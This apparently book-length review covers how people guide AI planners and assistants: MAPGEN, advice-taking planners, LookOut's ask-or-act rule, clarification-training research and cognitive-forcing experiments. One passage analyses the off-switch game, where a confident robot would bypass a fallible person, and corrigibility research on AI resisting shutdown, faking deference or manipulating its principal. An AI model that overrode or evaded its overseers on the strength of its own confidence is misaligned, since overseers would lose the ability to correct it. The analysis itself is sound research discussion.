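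In 2004 SpaceNews carried an announcement that MAPGEN had increased the mission's science by 20 to 40 percent. Rajan's team attributed this estimate to mission personnel, and the announcement does not explain how they reached it. No rover was running on hand-made plans for comparison. Rajan told siliconindia that in one test MAPGEN took 30 minutes to produce a plan that took four hours by hand. In an earlier test, the team had failed to produce any plan within the half-hour limit, which Rajan blamed partly on a lack of training. Barrett and colleagues report a time of four hours for the early mission, when MAPGEN was already in use, which suggests that the 30-minute time did not carry over directly to daily work.

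MAPGEN cost $3.25 million to develop, and Rajan put the cost of the mission at about $4.5 million per rover per day. Over the planned 90 days, a gain of 1 percent would have covered the development cost.

### Telling a planner how to do the job

MAPGEN's constraints mostly concerned time, but a planner can also accept advice about how to reach a goal. This idea goes back to *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which proposed the Advice Taker, a program whose behavior people would improve "merely by making statements to it". Karen Myers, a researcher at SRI International, developed the idea for automated planning. In *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, Myers (1996) objected that planners were black boxes that took in goals and returned plans, which left users little influence over the result.

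In *Domain Metatheories*, Myers (2000) uses travel examples to distinguish two kinds of advice. Role advice concerns who or what fills a part in the plan. For example, a traveler might ask to stay in three-star hotels while in Scotland. Method advice concerns the approach, and a traveler might ask not to fly between cities less than 200 miles apart. The planner turns each piece of advice into constraints on its choices, so the traveler can rule out short flights without listing them.

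Advice of this kind works only if the designers have labeled the planner's options in the terms people want to use. For example, a traveler can ask for a bike tour only if someone has marked which options are bike tours. The pilots who wanted more room around a storm ran into the same limit.

People may give advice that the planner cannot follow in full. Under what Myers calls strict enforcement, the planner then returns no plan. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) describes a softer method, which favors choices that fit the advice but disregards advice that would cause a conflict. Getting no plan is annoying, but users learn that their requests conflict. Soft enforcement produces a usable plan, but users may believe that a rule is in force when the planner has dropped it. A designer who chooses soft enforcement should have the planner list any advice it ignored.

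### Guiding a search

Advisable planners give people more say over the plan, but that doesn't show that the plans get better. In *Human-Guided Search*, Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2003) tested whether people could help a computer score higher on a goal set in advance. One task was to deliver as many packages as possible within a maximum driving distance. Another was to rearrange a diagram so that as few lines as possible crossed.

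People guided the search by giving each element of the current solution a "mobility". The computer can move high-mobility elements freely. It can't move low-mobility elements at all, and medium-mobility elements shift only when a high-mobility element moves past them. Take seven items in a row, in a problem where the only move is to swap neighbors. There are 5,040 possible orders. If a person freezes the third item and gives the fifth and sixth medium mobility, the first two items can still swap, and the last four have 12 orders that keep the fifth ahead of the sixth. That leaves 24 orders to search. (Klau and colleagues give 12, which seems to leave out the swap of the first two.)

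Four students, after two to four hours of training, guided the search for 10 minutes at a time. Without guidance, the same algorithm needed an average of 61 minutes to match them on the delivery problems and 79 minutes on the diagrams. The students' lead was less consistent than it appears from these averages. On the delivery problems, the unguided algorithm had beaten the guided result in 10 of 20 cases within 20 minutes, and in 16 of 20 after two and a half hours. On the diagrams, each side had won nine cases after two and a half hours, with two ties.

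People also helped with packing rectangles into a small space. After the computer had worked on each problem for two hours, users took about 15 minutes on average to find a packing 1 percentage point closer to the optimum. They had a target to aim for, which the computer did not. In a simplified version of protein folding, users found the search difficult to guide, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. The computer set new records on this problem on its own, using a type of move the researchers had invented while making the program easier to operate by hand.

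These experiments measured how well people search, a skill at which computers can overtake them. Klau and colleagues did not know whether guidance would matter more or less as algorithms got faster. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* offers some recent evidence from AI research. It compared an AI agent that kept revising a training script on its own with a session in which a person steered the same model for five minutes. The task was to train a language model on people's preferences, and 300 people judged the outputs. The steered session produced the only decisive wins. However, the test covered a single task, and Prolific has an interest in the result because it sells access to human participants. The scores also depended on human taste, which gave the person steering an advantage that the students guiding delivery routes did not have.

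### Constraints compared with approval

Approval covers a single plan, and it is sound only if the person has spotted every serious fault. A constraint applies to every plan the software produces from then on, including repairs made minutes before the deadline. A planner that enforces the constraint strictly cannot produce a plan that violates it, so nobody has to notice violations. A well-chosen constraint therefore prevents some of the wrong advice that review could correct only after it appeared.

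This advantage holds even when the machine is better at planning than the person. MAPGEN could handle far more start times than any scientist, but if three atmospheric images had to be half an hour apart to be useful, a schedule that ignored the spacing was bad no matter how many observations it contained. When an advisor outperforms its user, setting constraints is therefore a stronger way to steer it than approving its plans.

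The argument assumes that people know which constraints matter. David Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, argues that rover scientists often did not know this at first. They began without a clear idea of what was achievable, what each goal was worth or what they preferred, and worked this out by proposing options and examining them. A scientist might realize only after seeing a draft that they wanted to keep three of its activities but have one of them finished before 4 p.m. MAPGEN entered the process only after the group had settled on its goals, so it was little help in forming them.

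A badly chosen constraint can also do harm, as the ban on turbulence did on the San Antonio flight. People therefore need to see how a constraint changes the plan, and preferably what the plan would be without it.

David Smith proposes bringing the planner in earlier, to offer several plans that differ in ways people care about and to answer questions such as why it left out a goal. Myers had already built part of this, a method that divides scales such as cost and comfort into ranges and steers each plan toward a different combination of ranges. A traveler might see a cheap, uncomfortable trip beside an expensive, comfortable one. The designer still has to choose the scales, and if none measures what the traveler cares about, the plans may differ only in ways that don't matter to the traveler.

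NASA kept to the mixed-initiative approach. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the planning system for the next large rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory. NASA has since tried letting astronauts schedule their own work with a tool called Playbook, though Zheng and colleagues (2023) report that only one crew member on the International Space Station had done so by then. Astronauts can make up for some of what a planner lacks because they may change the order of tasks if they see that it makes no sense, whereas a rover carries out its commands even if everyone on Earth forgot a constraint.

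## LookOut and CollabLLM: when an assistant should ask instead of answer

MAPGEN never asked its operators questions, so they had to work out what guidance it lacked. An assistant that asks can draw out guidance that people would not have thought to give. It can also waste their time, so it needs a way to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a rule for this that researchers still build on.

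### LookOut's choice between waiting, asking and acting

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built the rule into LookOut, an assistant for the company's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to check their calendar or make an appointment. It learned to do this from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and could keep learning from each user's actions. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

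The rule considers how good each option would be if the user wanted to schedule something, and how good it would be if they didn't. Let *p* be the probability that they did. The expected value of acting is

E(act) = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

The expected values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form, and the assistant takes the option with the highest one.

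Suppose a wanted action is worth 1, an unwanted action is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. A question is worth 0.8 if the user wants the appointment, because they have to reply before they get it, and −0.1 if they don't. The expected values are then

- doing nothing: 0
- asking: 0.8p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.1
- acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 2p − 1 exceeds 0.9p − 0.1, which means *p* is above 9/11, or about 0.82. An assistant that could not ask would act whenever *p* was above 0.5.

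Now suppose an unwanted action has a value of −9, perhaps because the assistant sends the invitation instead of drafting it. The expected value of acting is then 10*p* − 9, and the assistant should ask if *p* is below 8.9/9.1, or about 0.98.

| Cost of an unwanted action | Cost of an unwanted question | Range of *p* in which the assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 to 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.11 to 0.98 |
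| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.71 |

The last row might describe a user who hates interruptions. If the penalty for an unwanted question were 0.8 or more, asking would never be the best option. Horvitz notes that unwanted actions also carry a larger penalty when the user is concentrating on something else, which moves the upper threshold back up.

LookOut's users could change these values or set the two thresholds directly. For example, a user could raise the upper threshold to 1 so that LookOut never drafted an appointment without asking. To limit the trouble its mistakes caused, LookOut opened the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing if it could not work out a day and time from the message. Horvitz does not report whether people scheduled meetings faster or more accurately with LookOut.

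### Choosing which question to ask

LookOut only had to ask about scheduling. A request to a language model can be unclear in dozens of ways, so the assistant also has to choose which question to ask. *Value of Information* (2026) extends the rule to this case. To score each possible question, the system estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer and averages the estimates. It then subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking, and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest score and stops asking when no score is above zero.

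By this measure, a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, as was true of the questions about report layout in the bridge example.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared this approach with methods that ask whatever reduces uncertainty most. On ambiguous factual questions, those methods were almost as accurate with GPT-5.4-mini but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. The researchers also tested their method on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests.

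### Why models trained on single replies tend to answer

Language models can ask about anything, but they often answer an unclear request straight away. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers train them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, makes a model more likely to produce replies that people rate highly. People usually rate one reply at a time. A clarifying question doesn't help the user until they answer it, so it tends to get a lower rating than a reply that looks complete.

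In one example from Wu and colleagues, a simulated user requested a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote the code at once, but the code also converted everything to lowercase and dropped common words, which the user had not requested. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. CollabLLM, the model that Wu and colleagues trained, began by asking about such choices, and its final code passed every test.

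The researchers then scored the two opening replies in several ways. A judge rating helpfulness preferred the finished code. Both replies scored zero for correctness, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored much higher than the code only when the score included the next two or three turns of the conversation.

CollabLLM's training uses a score of this kind. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The simulation does this several times, because the conversation could go in different directions. The reward for the reply is the average score of the resulting conversations:

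reward = average of [task success − length penalty + engagement]

Task success might mean code that passes its tests. The penalty grows, up to a limit, with the amount of text the user has to read and write. A language model rates engagement. A question therefore earns a high reward if the answer improves the result enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra reading and typing. This is close to Horvitz's rule, except that the model learns the value of a question from simulated conversations instead of calculating it each time.

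Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way and compared it with the original and with a version instructed to ask questions. The table shows the version of CollabLLM that produced their headline figures.

| Simulated task | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (percent of tests passed) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
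| Mathematics (percent correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The researchers report an average relative gain of 18.5 percent over the better alternative, but the absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points, on tasks that the small model mostly failed. They also report that conversations became 46.3 percent more interactive, which is less informative because the training directly rewarded engagement.

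On a set of questions unlike its training tasks, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 percent for the original model. It also asked more often when it did not need to, failing to give a direct answer to 28 percent of the clear questions, up from 10 percent.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. The version instructed to ask was the slowest, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A user of the original model objected that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". These results support asking as a way to make writing easier and more pleasant, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the documents,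 because participants rated their own.

### Rewarding the question itself

More recent projects measure how much missing information an assistant can recover by asking questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user, wrote a new description, and was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Without questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14 percent, so training had improved the questions rather than the guesses.

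The researchers then tested the model on 76 people, who tried to describe a photograph well enough for an image generator to recreate it. Participants could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture, compared with 4.90 with the untrained version. They also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and their pictures came out closer to the original. But the trained model asked longer questions and got longer answers, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267.

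This is some of the best evidence that training with simulated users carries over to real people. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they knew exactly what they were aiming for. People who ask an AI for career advice often don't have such a clear goal, and a good question might change their goal as well as reveal it.

The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop. In simulations where it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered less than it did with a fixed number. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, treat this as a separate skill with its own reward. Their model gains points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses the same number for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Another reward scores the quality of the question by how much the user's reply raises the probability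 that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer.

In a test on financial tables, the system trained with both rewards asked a clarifying question on 87 percent of ambiguous requests and 26 percent of clear ones. Without the reward for deciding when to ask, it asked on only 17 percent of the ambiguous requests. Without the reward for quality, it still asked on 76 percent of them, but its answers afterward were less accurate. One request was for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and didn't name a year. An untrained model asked for "more context", and the simulated user repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant.

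An assistant that asks for clarification on about 26 percent of clear requests may still be annoying, because only about 16 percent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

Some questions are relevant but impossible for the user to answer. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examined reports of software bugs. Removing information from the reports cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Error messages seemed to matter most, though the ranking was uncertain. People who report a bug can usually copy an error message, but they can't describe the program's internal state. The researchers trained a small model to ask for information that was both useful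 and available. Its questions helped the agent as much as GPT-5's did, and it asked an average of 3.0 instead of 5.1. A language model with the full report played the user, so the test shows which facts the report contained, and a real user might know more or less than the report did.

### When to interrupt

A useful question can come at a bad moment. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments from 2004 and 2008 in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did a task and how easily they recovered. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help after opening a long email, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when the message was longer.

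Luo and colleagues recently tested unprompted help in a sliding-block experiment. The same program worked out the AI's moves whether a button or a timer triggered them, so the quality of the help did not differ. Participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents per AI move. They viewed the timed help more positively even when they finished with little money left. However, they had set the timer themselves and could stop the AI at any point. The result suggests that people like unprompted help when they control what triggers it, and they might react differently if the AI chose when to help.

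Luo and colleagues also describe a study by Kuang and colleagues of people who look for usability problems in software. An AI made suggestions before, during or after each problem. The timing did not significantly affect performance, but participants preferred suggestions that came immediately after a possible problem. In both studies, timing affected how people felt about the help more than how well they did.

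Timing becomes more complicated when one person supervises several AI agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for a missing fact, ask the person, or work on other parts of the task. In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the reply. The best question for the person to answer next depends on everything else in the queue, so no method that scores each agent's question separately is always optimal. In synthetic cases, a policy based on how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

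### Confident systems have less reason to ask

Under Horvitz's rule and its successors, guidance is valuable because it gives the assistant information about what the person wants. The more an assistant already knows, the less it gains by asking. Theorists study this with assistance games, models in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows, and the AI has to learn it from what the person says and does.

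*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this idea to whether a robot would let someone turn it off. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot can act, shut itself down, or let the person decide. Shutting down is worth zero. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, so acting is worth 2*p* − 1 on average. If the person blocks every bad action and allows every good one, letting them decide is worth *p* on average. When *p* is above one half, letting the person decide therefore gains the robot 1 − *p* over acting. The gain is 0.3 when the robot is 70 percent sure the action is good, 0.01 when it is 99 percent sure, and zero when it is certain.

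If the person sometimes decides wrongly, with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth p − e. This beats acting only if *e* is less than 1 − p, so the person must be less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 99 percent sure would bypass a person who errs 5 percent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model, where the robot never disables its off-switch if the person is perfectly rational, but leaves it alone with a fallible person only if the robot is uncertain.

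Earlier, the same comparison determined whether a human reviewer improves on an AI's answers. Here, the AI makes the comparison itself, using its own estimate of how often it is right.

If that estimate is sound, the assistant is right to stop asking, because users don't want to confirm the obvious. But an overconfident assistant will act when it should ask. In the calendar example where an unwanted action is worth −9, an assistant that is 99 percent sure will act. If assistants that sure are right only 90 percent of the time, acting is worth 0 on average, while asking would have been worth 0.71.

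Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) explain in *Position* that a system can be confident and wrong because its probabilities cover only the possibilities it represents. The flight-planning tool, for example, could not represent doubt about the weather forecast, so more calculation would not have led it to ask about the gap between the storms. Kaur and colleagues add that acting early can change the situation in ways that hide the mistake.

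Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason, and their answers did not consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra effort composing an answer instead of considering whether to ask.

A designer can avoid the problem by requiring confirmation however confident the system is. *Never the Number* (Zhelun Wu, 2026) describes a system for querying business data that restates each request in ordinary language and calculates nothing until the user agrees. If it can't match a request to a question it can answer, it asks for more detail or suggests questions it can handle. The system doesn't need to estimate its own reliability to do this. Confirmation protects users when the system misinterprets a request with high confidence, as long as they read the restatement. However, users can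 ask only questions the designers anticipated, and the paper gives no performance figures.

An assistant may also have a reason to ask that has nothing to do with getting information. M R and colleagues suggest that a question lets the user make a decision the model would otherwise have made by default, which gives the user a larger part in authoring the result. Someone writing a wedding speech may want to choose the tone themselves, even if the AI could have predicted their choice. The formulas could include a value for this, but somebody would have to decide how large it should be.

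### Making correction the goal

Some researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they protect people's ability to correct them as an end in itself, regardless of what they expect to learn. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility an AI's only overriding goal. The system would aim to empower a designated person, its principal, to understand, guide, change and stop it. It would accept shutdown, explain its reasoning, and seek advice before doing anything irreversible.

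Potham and Harms worry that almost any goal other than keeping the principal in control gives a capable AI a reason to resist changes, because it may no longer achieve that goal if people switch it off or alter it. Resisting would defeat the goal of keeping the principal in control. They also suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself, since a mostly corrigible system would help its principal find and fix the remaining flaws.

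A corrigible AI would not have to ask about everything. In one of their examples, an AI finds a refrigerator door open, closes it, and tells the principal. If the principal left it open on purpose, they can still let the food warm up later, but nobody can restore spoiled food. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found in simulations that when users could easily correct an answer afterward, the system asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall. Keeping actions visible and reversible can therefore replace some questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, like sending an email or demolishing a bridge.

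The design hurts performance when the AI is better than the person. In the off-switch example, a robot that is right 99 percent of the time loses 0.04 per decision by leaving the choice to a person who errs 5 percent of the time. If the robot is right only 90 percent of the time, it gains 0.05 by deferring. Corrigibility protects against overconfidence, and it is more valuable when mistakes are severe or hard to undo.

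The most obvious objection is that a principal may give bad orders. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. An AI that refuses counts as a failure because it is pursuing a goal other than keeping the principal in control. An AI also counts as a failure if it is told to throw out all the food in a pantry and gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms respond by proposing certified principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits on some harmful actions. Such limits are sensible, but they fit poorly with a single goal, because either something outside the AI enforces them or the AI has a second goal that can override its principal.

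A defender could reply that societies have laws and institutions for dealing with people who misuse powerful tools, but little experience with tools that resist correction. This is a reasonable argument for making corrigibility a high priority, but a weaker one for making it the only priority, especially if a single order could do irreversible harm before any institution reacted.

It is also unclear how to train such a system. Potham and Harms criticize current methods because they produce models that look aligned but aren't, yet their own plan includes several of those methods, with rewards for corrigible behavior. A model trained this way could learn to look deferential without being so. They propose testing for this, including for false compliance and gradual manipulation of the principal, but the paper is a research agenda and reports no results.

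Manipulation is especially hard to rule out, because an AI can obey every instruction while influencing what the instructions are. If it describes only two ways to repair a bridge, the engineer may choose freely between them and never learn of a third. She would still have the authority to correct the AI, but no reason to use it. Most advisors also answer to more than one person. The engineer might prioritize ambulance routes while the elected county board prioritizes traffic. Potham and Harms leave oversight by several principals to later work.

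## Laboratory experiments that make people think before accepting the AI's answer

A person can have full authority to correct an advisor and still accept whatever it proposes, because checking takes effort. Cognitive forcing uses the interface to get people to make that effort. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely judge each recommendation and its explanation individually, and instead form a general impression of how good the system is, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

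### Finding the carbohydrates

In the experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavor, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few carbohydrates.

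Two of the designs displayed the AI's suggestion immediately. They listed the ingredients it had recognized and explained how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of the two also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but changed when people saw them:

- after choosing an answer on their own
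- after waiting 30 seconds
- only if they clicked a button to ask

Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of every 12. Some participants also answered a set of questions without any AI.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
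| Followed the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI on the questions the AI got wrong. The designs did not differ significantly.

Forcing also failed to raise accuracy over the whole set of questions, and the formula for team accuracy suggests why. With a quarter of the advice wrong, the averages imply that forcing raised the share of wrong advice that people corrected (*c*) from 0.08 to 0.27, but lowered the share of right advice that they kept (*h*) from about 0.72 to 0.67. The first change adds nearly five points to accuracy, but the second removes nearly four. Both groups stayed well below the 75 percent that the AI would have scored by itself. The drop in *h* is inferred from rounded averages, but it fits the idea that people who become more skeptical also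 reject some good advice. Forcing is therefore easiest to justify where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

### Whether people disliked it, and who gained

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than this suggests. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but they trusted them only slightly less (3.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.91) and were only slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78). Neither of these last two differences was significant.

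The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. Participants who trusted and liked their system more did worse when it was wrong. But this would probably happen even if everyone used the same design, because people who trust an AI more tend to follow more of its mistakes.

The researchers also divided participants by "need for cognition", a trait measuring how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people high in this trait, and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest. Only the first gain was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, because people high in the trait were already better at the task.

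On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, though, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent, so they may differ less than the warning implies. People who enjoyed thinking also trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the other designs, while people low in the trait rated both about the same.

### Explanations that people can check

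If people ignore explanations because reading them takes effort, an explanation that takes less effort might work where a longer one fails. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in five studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. Over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn. The researchers suggest that explanations failed in some earlier studies because they did not make the AI's answer easy enough to verify. They also interpret cognitive forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes.

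The meal experiment fits this account. The explanations gave figures for the replacements, but the AI's error was missing an ingredient. Participants could catch this error only by comparing the list of recognized ingredients with the photograph, and the figures gave them no reason to do so.

Explanations did better in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a full one, or a partial one intended to make people work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more, probably because people can check a path by adding up the lengths, so leaving out part of the explanation only made checking harder.

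*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support in a task about choosing meals for people with diabetes, with 18 people using each kind. Participants answered each of 20 questions three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after getting the support. The support was a written explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a chart of past performance, questions from the AI, or a request to rate their own confidence and guess the AI's.

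Before any of this support appeared, people showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. They changed 94 of 203 correct first answers (46 percent) to incorrect ones when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of 481 wrong first answers (42 percent) when it was right.

Displaying the AI's confidence then raised accuracy significantly, but the AI's questions and the requests for confidence ratings did not. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompts to reflect may have lowered performance, but their figures show only that it did not improve significantly. The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of explanation helped. One problem with the design is that everyone had already answered alone and then reconsidered, so the support was added to an answer-first procedure. A participant who had to give confidence ratings commented, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase".

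Still, the contrast between the two kinds of support makes sense, because the AI's confidence gave people new information about which answers to doubt. Questions only prompted them to think harder, which helps if there is something to find. One participant who got questions did notice that the AI kept identifying pizza on a plate that had none.

### Adjusting the help to a person's trust

All of these designs treat suspicious and credulous users alike. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason varied the help according to how much each person trusted the AI at that moment. Lay participants answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, in sequences of 30 problems. They answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

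Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their next mistake. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

If the last rating was below 5, the system added a few sentences supporting its answer. If the rating was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a separate experiment on the science questions, it imposed a 10-second pause when trust was high, which also reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking had no such benefit. The message was untrue, since the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

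The headline figures are the best results from two separate experiments. Supporting explanations at moments of low trust reduced inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance added together) by 38 percent, and counterarguments at moments of high trust improved accuracy by 20 percent. Both figures apply only to problems on which the person and the AI first disagreed. In a later test with a real language model instead of the simulated AI, accuracy on such problems rose from 58.4 to 67.8 percent at moments of very low or high trust.

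Explanations helped less when the system showed them every time, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. These results are some of the best evidence for showing explanations selectively. However, people who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may account for some of the benefit.

The system relies on users to report their trust after every problem. That would be tiresome in daily work, where people also seldom learn the right answer straight away. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, using clues such as the AI's recent accuracy. The best method's estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings, and no method was good at detecting very high or low trust.

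High trust can also be justified. In the diagnosis task, the AI was right 71 percent of the time and the doctors were right 74 percent of the time on their own, so some skepticism did little harm. If the AI were right 98 percent of the time, 49 out of 50 counterarguments would be against a correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a better system would compare the person's trust with the AI's reliability. They also want designers to tell users that the system is tracking their trust, which seems like a minimum requirement when the software chooses whether users see arguments for or against an answer.

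A simpler alternative is to show everyone the case for both sides. In *Dissenting Explanations*, people judged whether reviews were deceptive, and seeing an explanation for the opposite conclusion to the AI's reduced over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, proposes showing clinicians two competing diagnoses with an argument for each. The flight-planning work similarly suggested displaying the best route on each side of a storm. Fregosi and colleagues point out that studies rarely measure whether people still feel that a decision is their own, and they have written a questionnaire to measure this. That feeling matters for accountability, but a clinician could have it even if both diagnoses are wrong.

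### Admitting that nobody knows

Most of these experiments require an answer to every question, although the right response is sometimes "I don't know." Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people that option in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

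In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, while those who could consult the AI declined 6 percent of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In a further experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

The researchers then paid participants 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question. People with access to the AI consulted it less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They gave more correct answers (16 percent instead of 11) and declined to answer more often (8 percent instead of 2). People without AI declined 41 percent of the time under the same payments. The effect also appeared when the advice came up automatically, as it does in many search engines.

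Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to believe one about films, and several newer models often got most of these questions right. The experiments do show that people failed to recognize a kind of question on which this AI was unreliable, and that they stopped using the one response that would have protected them.

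An advisor can also decline to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's abstentions affect whether people accept the advice it does give. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions. One group got advice every time, while the other was told that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then compared how often each group accepted the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

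People who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted 53 percent of this advice if the AI had sometimes been silent and 38 percent if it had always spoken. For everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 percent, a difference that was not significant by itself. The effect of silence depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on their actual accuracy. Silence seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience. Among those who always got advice, acceptance on questions they had first answered wrongly fell from 57 to 41 percent during the session, although the advice was sound throughout.

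Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental burden, because the self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI was sometimes silent, but they estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Another possible reason is that, on two of the middle decisions, the AI told the comparison group to pick another option even if theirs was equally good. The researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements explained the decline, but the experiment still compares silence with advice that a good system might have left out.

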